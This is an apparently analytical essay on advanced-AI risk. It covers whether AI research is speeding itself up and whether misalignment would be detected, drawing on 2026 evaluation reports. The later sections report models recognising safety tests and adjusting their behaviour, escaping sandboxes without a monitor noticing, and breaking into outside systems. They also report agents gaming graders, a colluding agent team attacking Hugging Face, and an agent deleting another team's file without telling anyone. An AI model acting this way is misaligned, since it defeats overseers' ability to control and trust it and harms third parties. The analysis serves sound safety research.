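Misalignment is only one of the ways in which Barak thinks advanced AI could go very badly. He groups the possibilities into five families, which can overlap:

- People use AI for a catastrophic cyberattack, or to make biological or other weapons.
- AI systems escape control and disempower or harm people.
- A few people take over a democracy, through extreme wealth or by using AI to enforce authoritarian rule.
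- Authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones.
- Several smaller crises combine into what he calls a "hot mess", with no single cause.

He expects AI to go well, but guesses that if it doesn't, the hot mess will be the cause. In one of his examples, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack. The US government panics and restricts new models to national security and the laboratories' own research. China starts a secret programme in response, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. The US restriction, which the government intended for safety, helps create the secretive race that the Take-Off scenarios describe.

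The best reason for treating the dangers together is that a remedy for one can make another worse. Restricting the best models to a few trusted people makes them harder to misuse but gives those people more power. Even successful alignment has this drawback, because perfectly obedient AI officials would not leak, protest or resign, as human officials sometimes do when a government orders them to persecute its opponents. Barak would rather give legislatures, courts and journalists powerful AI of their own than let AI decide for itself when to disobey a government. Having their own AI would let them keep up with the officials they oversee.

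People who rank misalignment first among AI risks can answer that humanity could recover from a terrible attack, and that dictatorships have fallen before, but that humanity might never regain control from a superintelligence. This argument is strong for misuse but weaker for dictatorship, because a regime with tireless AI police and soldiers might last far longer than any in history. Even someone who ranks misalignment first has reason to ask whether a measure against it would give one government or company lasting control.

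Because of similar worries, Kapoor and Narayanan prefer preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents (resilience) over keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands (nonproliferation). Hospitals and power grids could use AI to find their own security flaws, and companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences. These defences would help whether the attacker was a criminal or a misaligned AI. They argue that nonproliferation would delay the spread of dangerous AI by only a few months, because rivals soon match the best models. Nuclear inspectors could track enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent in AI.

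Supporters of export controls would say advanced chips are the equivalent. Kapoor and Narayanan regard those controls as reasonable for preserving a national lead but much less useful for keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. The two sides also favor opposite policies on open-weight models, which make it easier for defenders to prepare but harder for anyone to recall a dangerous system. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, and this question is an example.

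Resilience also depends on timing, because it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and local governments to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has done little of this so far. Gradual progress would leave time to do better, but in a take-off lasting a year or two, the slow institutions that they expect to delay AI's spread would also delay the defences against it.

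## How quickly AI research could speed itself up

The slow spread of AI through hospitals and law firms offers little protection if AI research can speed itself up inside a few companies. For that to happen, AI must do much of the research, and the research must improve AI enough to keep the process accelerating. Companies have published a good deal about how much of the research AI now does, but much less about whether the resulting improvements are large enough to sustain the acceleration.

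### When better AI makes progress accelerate

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. Doubling the efficiency of its algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles its monthly research effort. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last. Progress accelerates only if the company's research effort grows faster than the effort each doubling requires.

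Forecasters often describe this with a number r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. A high r means low recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula, and people can try to measure it. The time each doubling takes, as a multiple of the time the previous one took, is:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The top of the fraction is how much more effort the new doubling needs, and the 2 at the bottom reflects the doubled number of researchers. If the first doubling takes a year, the next four go like this:

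| r | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | 9.9 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0, 4.8 | 3.3 years |

If r is 1, efficiency grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last until efficiency approaches a physical limit. If r is below 1, AI researchers still help, but progress slows unless something else sustains it.

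In practice, AI also improves because companies keep buying chips. In April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations estimated that training compute (the computing power used to train a model) was growing by a factor of four to five a year, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about three. AI could therefore improve quickly for years even with r below 1, as long as the money and chips lasted.

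Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought calls acceleration without extra chips a software-only intelligence explosion. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) examines one reason why past progress might make r look too high. Some algorithms bring large gains only in very large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Part of such a gain comes from the growth in computing power, and that part would not recur if the number of chips stopped growing. Davidson thinks the distortion is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and computing power grows little in that time. But he is guessing how often companies do this, and he asks them to publish the data.

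To measure where efficiency gains come from, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. This suggests that, at least at small scale, ideas about model design, which people tend to imagine an AI researcher producing, account for the smaller part of past gains. The finding doesn't rule out AI speeding up its own research, because AI can help to filter data as well as design algorithms.

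### Chips, experiments and the slowest step

So far we have assumed that the AI does all the research. Suppose instead that it makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% as slow as before. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. The fast part would take 8 days and the slow part 20, or about 70% of the total. Even if the AI did the fast part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could not exceed fivefold.

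OpenAI likewise expects that the tasks AI automates least will take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and that computing power for experiments may matter more as other limits fall away. The number of experiments per researcher at the company reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of chips had also grown a great deal, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI.

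The 80/20 example assumes that nothing can substitute for the slow step. But researchers who lack chips can often compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run, and then the speed-up has no fixed limit. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model of this kind, in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Research output grows with the square root of each, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the output. Parrack's comparison of American and Chinese laboratories implied much the same relationship.

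This bottleneck raises the r needed for a take-off. If doubling the labour raises output by a factor of only 1.4, r has to exceed 2, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate on a fixed number of chips. A company with an r of 1.5 would move from the bottom row of the table to a row where each doubling takes 12% longer than the last.

But better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If a discovery halves the cost of training a model of a given quality, the company can run twice as many experiments on such models, and the bottleneck eases. The bottleneck remains if the informative experiments are those run at the size of the newest and largest model, since they cost as much as before. I. J. Good's original argument did not account for these effects, and they are probably where well-informed people now disagree most about the speed of a take-off.

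### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is accelerating its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and interviews. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

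To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. With the Centre for Future Generations' figures of fourfold yearly growth in compute and threefold in efficiency, the total grows twelvefold a year. Doubling that pace means fitting two years' growth into one, which is 12 × 12 = 144-fold. If compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency must grow 36-fold, which is about 3.3 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

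Cotra estimates a factor of two to three for this step. Labour is only half of what research needs, so the factor has to be squared, which gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because faster research also uses up ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate that internal models help them by a factor of about twelve.

That agreement is weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Counts of code are little better as evidence. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculates from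 the same figure that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Estimates of the speed-up in labour therefore range from a little over two times to about twelve times.

The doubled pace may have an explanation other than AI-driven research. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which reinforcement learning trains to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models sped up similarly about a year later. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have got the benefit of reasoning models later than OpenAI did. If AI-driven research were compounding with that benefit, one might expect the frontier to have sped up twice, to four times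 its old pace.

Another commenter, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits well with a jump at Anthropic's Mythos models followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. In this account, the faster progress comes from Anthropic's own use of Mythos. That is a feedback loop, but a weaker one than a doubled pace suggests. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) attributes a speed-up in general capabilities mainly to models using more computing power on each task. Neither this explanation nor the one based on reasoning training depends on a feedback loop.

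The METR staff's view that AI caused most of the acceleration deserves some weight, because they saw evidence that these critics did not. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can reasonably believe that the pace doubled but remain unsure why.

### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

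OpenAI measures automation by tracking the individual tasks its researchers give to AI agents. An AI classifier uses the records to judge whether the agent succeeded and estimate how long the task would have taken a person. According to OpenAI, by October 2026 agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates vary greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs, but Udinmwen reports that they failed 75% of the time at complex code for inference, which means running finished models.

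These are real tasks, so they are better evidence than most benchmarks, but they are still weak evidence about research as a whole. The success rate could understate progress because researchers choose what to delegate and hand over harder work as agents improve. It could also overstate progress because OpenAI's earlier analysis left out sessions where the classifier could not determine the outcome, and those may include many of the subtle failures.

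Longer tasks need more human help. In the six months before September, a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

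Use of the agents has grown faster than their success. The median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, rising to $2,400 by October. In August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. If progress depended only on hours worked, it would have quadrupled, but OpenAI does not think that happened.

### Judging which experiment to run

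Chips limit how many experiments a company can run, and this is the tightest constraint on how quickly AI research could speed itself up. An AI that chose experiments better would loosen that constraint. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests this skill separately from coding. It sets eight open-ended AI research tasks in which the AI designs experiments and draws conclusions, while the same coding agent always does the programming. It compares the AI with the best human attempt at each task, from a group of 24 recruited experts.

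Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is some of the stronger evidence for a fast take-off, because many people expected research taste to be automated last.

It also seems to contradict other findings from the same autumn. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included in METR's new tests some tasks that rely heavily on judgement. They asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

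The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that the tests measure different abilities. In *TasteVal*, someone has already chosen a problem worth solving and decided what counts as solving it, whereas METR's models had to come up with something that experts would want. Kapoor's system also struggled with this broader kind of judgement. A company could make a lot of progress with AI that excels at experiments and people who choose the problems, but the people would then be the slow 20%.

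### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to carry out tasks. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. After the words "I really like", for example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. A model that gives the right word a 25% chance scores 1.39, and one that gives it 50% scores 0.69. These scores are then averaged over many words.

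*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, seven times as fast. The probability a model typically assigns to the correct next word used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

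A break that sharp may come from a company catching up on delayed work rather than from the start of a take-off. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human ideas, and then made good use of chips that it previously couldn't. The curve would flatten again once the company had caught up.

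The flat loss before the break supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, that newer models split text into different units than older ones do, and that OpenAI's test sample is small.

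Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability scale and o3 scored 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke sharply from its trend but two broad capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long outputs. If so, a model that predicts text better might improve little on tasks that reward long reasoning, at least until its developer has trained it for them.

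For these reasons, the loss data seem weaker evidence of a feedback loop than the seven-to-one ratio makes them look. They do show that pretraining could still improve, when some people who expected progress to level off had thought it likely that it couldn't.

### Where AI already outdoes experts

Mathematics gives the clearest case. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, so the recent annual rate is sixteen times the old record.

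djbinder found no sign that AI mostly produces counterexamples, which a long search can find without much understanding. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

So AI can outdo the best people at work that took them decades, and can go from hardly contributing to dominating within a year. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check proofs, which gives reinforcement learning a reliable score, and because mathematicians do not have to wait for experiments. The expert threshold also covers a great deal of work that has neither advantage.

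Even in programming, automated checks are an imperfect measure of quality. METR reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up at all. The research institute Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, beginning around the arrival of reasoning models. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused reinforcement learning on this kind of setting.

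AI research resembles mathematics more than one might think. Whether a new training method lowers the loss can be measured numerically, and an AI can try thousands of variations. But each trial requires chips, a method that works in small models may fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable steps, such as deciding that models should reason at length, begin with no score to improve. The agents in Owen and Bye's test fell far short of a human invention even though the gain was measurable. AI's success in mathematics therefore makes a take-off more plausible than it was a year ago, but it doesn't show that AI can yet supply the ideas a take-off would need.

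### What current forecasts predict

In October 2026, the *Free Press Journal*'s *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the highest. He proposes testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

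His co-founder Shane Legg forecasts an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In late November, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported that Legg thought this more likely than not before 2028 and provisionally put the chance at 65%. Legg's date is earlier than Hassabis's, but the two men need not disagree, because a system could match a typical office worker at everything and still be far less capable than Einstein.

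A take-off needs AI that can do AI research, and forecasts of when that will arrive differ by years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected near-complete automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. The METR model that predicts 99% automation in about 2032 dates from February 2026, before most of the year's evidence of acceleration. Lifland's median forecast for the start of a take-off, mid-2032, is older still.

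The most aggressive estimate is Cotra's "naive extrapolation", in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. "Naive" is a fair label, because the extrapolation takes one measured doubling of the pace and assumes the next will follow, when that depends on r and on the supply of chips. But METR's staff had been surprised by how far the pace had already risen. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Forecasters who have just underestimated the pace should probably widen their range in both directions and move its middle earlier.

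### Measurements that could tell take-off from steady progress

A doubled pace could be part of a take-off or a single step up to a new steady rate. The most useful further evidence would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more chips. Raschka wants OpenAI's loss plotted against the computing power used to train each model instead of the model's date. If the recent models lie on the old curve, OpenAI's progress came from larger training runs. If they lie well below it, the algorithms improved, and the next step would be to find out whether people or AI improved them.

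Companies could then estimate r if they recorded how much research effort, human and AI, went into each gain in efficiency. They would also need to test old and new algorithms at several sizes, since Davidson's objection concerns gains that appear only in large runs. A company could also run a controlled trial, randomly assigning research projects to its newest model or to one from a year earlier, with the same allowance of chips. The difference in results would show how much AI contributed, without relying on guesses from a survey. The trial would slow the company's progress somewhat, which is an obstacle in a race.

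Outsiders can most simply check for a feedback loop by watching whether the pace of improvement rises again. If reasoning models explain the earlier speed-up, Anthropic's models should keep improving at about twice the old rate. With a feedback loop, the rate should climb to three times the old one, then four, without a matching rise in spending on chips. Progress on open-ended research would be stronger evidence of a loop than further records in mathematics.

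Such a rise could go unnoticed for a long time. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, algorithmic progress would be only a quarter faster after 12 months and about 60% faster after 21. METR estimates Anthropic's current speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, a range too wide to detect either change. A faster take-off would be easier to recognise but might leave no time to act on that knowledge. The Centre for Future Generations considered a scenario in which a developer goes from automating half of its research to superintelligence in less than a month, which is shorter than the interval between most companies' published measurements.

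## Whether misalignment would be noticed in time

If a company can miss a change in the pace of its own research, it could also miss a change in its models' goals. But evaluators do catch a lot of misbehaviour. In a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

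Take-off scenarios assume that much worse misalignment would go unnoticed. This might happen because models recognise when they are being tested, AI graders reward work that only looks good, AI systems train and judge their own successors, and people have far too much to read. Researchers measured parts of this in 2026, and the evidence is much better for some problems than for others.

### Models that recognise a test

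A safety test is informative only if the model behaves roughly as it would outside the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can also often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

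Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something narrower. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the 43% with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The two measures come from different tests, but together they suggest that Mythos 5.2 nearly always suspects a test and acts on that suspicion less than half the time.

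cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the suspicion changes behaviour, including whether it makes the model behave better or worse. Either is possible. A model might behave well because it expects someone to mark it down, or behave badly because it thinks nothing around it is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model that believed those instructions had less reason to hold back.

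The evidence shows that models often recognise tests and that this sometimes affects their behaviour. The idea that a model would use this recognition to protect a goal of its own is still conjecture.

### How to read a falling rate

Anthropic's clearest sign of improvement comes from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what an AI system can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

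Suspicion of being tested could explain the whole fall only if it made Mythos 5.2 behave well in 92% of scenarios. This assumes that the model is otherwise as badly behaved as Mythos 5, and that it behaves perfectly whenever it acts on a suspicion of being tested. If it did so in only 43% of scenarios, its measured rate would drop from 39% to about 22%, which is still seven times the 3.1% that Anthropic found. AISI's 96% is high enough to explain the fall, but only if merely considering the possibility of a test always made the model behave well.

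This is a rough guide because it combines figures from different tests. Mythos 5 probably recognised some tests too, so suspicion would explain even less of the fall. Better training therefore seems likely to explain much of the improvement, unless Anthropic's tools miss most of the suspicion that affects behaviour. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness made newer models behave better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

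In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines an AI company with a chart showing a steep fall in incidents. One employee extends the line and concludes that a big enough model should never cause trouble. Another points out that the AI may just be getting better at not being caught. Karnofsky compares this with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean while running an unusually sophisticated doping operation. The comparison shows why a low incident count can't establish whether an AI is safe or hiding its misbehavior. It gives no reason to think that concealment is the likelier explanation, since most cyclists who pass a drug test have not hidden anything.

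Models may also become better at escaping control while trying it less often. AISI asked models to get out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. AISI reported in December that, in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an escape that the monitor missed. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complex actions. AISI used a pre-release version without safeguards, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a released model would do this. They do show that safety now depends more on what the model is inclined to do, which is harder to test than its skill.

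Anthropic has become somewhat less confident despite better test results. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. Mythos 5.2 is also rated "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with that rating but rejects the company's assessment of a separate risk.

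### Cheating rates across developers

In early December, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lets outsiders compare companies by how often their AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes fooling the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without telling anyone.

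| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The cheating rates in the top and bottom rows differ almost eightyfold. If cheating were an unavoidable result of training capable models, the rates would probably be closer together, and two of the most capable models would probably not be near the top. Developers can apparently do a lot to reduce cheating. However, some of the difference could come from how well each model recognises a test, and the tracker's rates do not separate this from differences in the models' tendency to cheat.

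### Graders that reward a good impression

Models cheat on tests of skill as well as tests of conduct. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules in the institute's cybersecurity tests, and that GPT-5.4 did so about 14% of the time. Evaluators who miss the cheating will overestimate the model's abilities, and training will reward cheating that goes undetected.

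Better graders help, but they also need checking. NIST, the American standards agency, used an AI tool to search old test transcripts for cheating and had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. This protects against false accusations but does much less to catch cheating that the tool never flagged, and NIST acknowledges that it may have missed some. The agency also expects the problem to grow if more capable models find new ways to cheat.

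Karnofsky worries that when a developer catches a model cheating and trains it to stop, the model may instead learn to avoid being caught. Training a model not to invent data, for example, might teach it to invent data only where nobody is likely to repeat the experiment. In Karnofsky's story, repeated corrections of this kind lead AI systems to plan further and further ahead to avoid discovery.

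Nobody has shown that ordinary training has pushed a model that far. The most serious incident of 2026 does show how much effort AI agents can put into getting a better mark from an automated scorer. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 of its agents apart, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the break-in at another company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

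### AI that checks AI

People cannot read everything that AI systems now write. Anthropic found three of its four cybersecurity incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million, and had Claude review those. At five minutes each, a person would need nearly 400 years of full-time work to read the flagged transcripts alone.

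The larger scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring if Claude is a competent and honest judge of other Claude models. The scan also looked first for signs of internet access, so it could have missed misbehaviour that happened entirely offline.

The volume of AI work matters less in fields where a computer can check it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that the model wrote a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A computer can check such a proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. No such check exists for whether a new training method has left a model with the wrong goals. Companies use AI to review that work because no other reviewer is fast enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) even includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

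A reviewer that has the same blind spots as the model it reviews will miss the same faults. This could easily happen, without any bad intent, if one model helps to train the next and then grades it. A model might also deliberately shield its successor or pass its own goals on to it, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, but this stronger claim remains conjecture.

Monitors work better when they can read a model's reasoning, but written reasoning is becoming less dependable. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Models that can work out more without writing it down leave less for a monitor to read. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though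 they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI does not know how often models leave content out without being told to.

In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

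### Agents that cheat together

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in large teams. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together on several large projects to fool or tamper with the scorer. METR found that together they reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone.

One incident doesn't show how readily cheating spreads in general. To measure that, researchers need controlled experiments comparing agents who see a teammate cheat with agents who don't.

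Even if cheating doesn't spread between agents, a low rate per agent can make it likely that someone in a large team cheats. If each agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's tests, the chance that at least one of 250 independent agents cheats is about 87%. If the agents can communicate, others might then join in. The 87% is only an illustration, because the rate will vary with the task. But a company that wants an honest team of agents needs to test the team as a whole.

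AI reviewers that can communicate might also stop making independent mistakes, which would remove much of the benefit of having several. This is conjecture, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack were doing tasks, and agents assigned to catch cheating might behave better.

### From cheating to concealed goals

An agent that fakes a result gets a better score on that task. The leading system in the British Take-Off story, by contrast, has a goal that lasts across tasks, and it hides it even when no score is at stake. The cheating that evaluators measured in 2026 does not show that any current model has such a goal.

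*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the common view that small-scale cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That seems reasonable as a precaution, since a model that ignores a boundary to free up disk space might well ignore one in a hospital. But the cause in both cases could be a narrow drive to finish the task, which a developer could find and correct without having to outwit a model with a hidden plan.

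Evidence that a model had given up reward to protect an aim would connect the two more strongly. The Hugging Face incident comes closest, because some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group, but the group was still trying to beat the scorer. Stronger evidence would be a model that accepted a worse score, without helping any other agent's score, because a better one would have led its developers to change its goals.

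A model pushing for the same outcome, such as more access or less supervision, in many unrelated tasks where that outcome gained it nothing would also be evidence of a lasting goal. Cheating in many kinds of task would not be enough, because a general habit of taking shortcuts would explain it equally well.

After training misbehaviour away, developers can also check whether it returns whenever a model believes nobody is watching. If it does, the training probably taught concealment. AISI has found that models sometimes act differently when they are monitored, which is a reason to run this test more often. To do it well, researchers need situations that models believe are real, or tools that can reduce a model's suspicion by changing its internals. If Mythos 5.2 still left its sandbox only about 3% of the time under those conditions, the evidence that it had really improved would be much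 stronger.

In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training processes, details of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each of these supports at most "unlikely" by itself, and two support only "somewhat unlikely", but together they support "very unlikely" if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that reliably recognised tests would undermine at least two of them, since Anthropic's knowledge of its earlier models also comes partly from tests. Anthropic lists among the limits of its analysis that models might recognise tests without being detected, and that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as it grows.

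### Fewer chances to find a fault

Investigations take time even when everyone cooperates. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the events it studied. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 appeared 80 days after AISI reported the incident. The fourth of Anthropic's own cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August.

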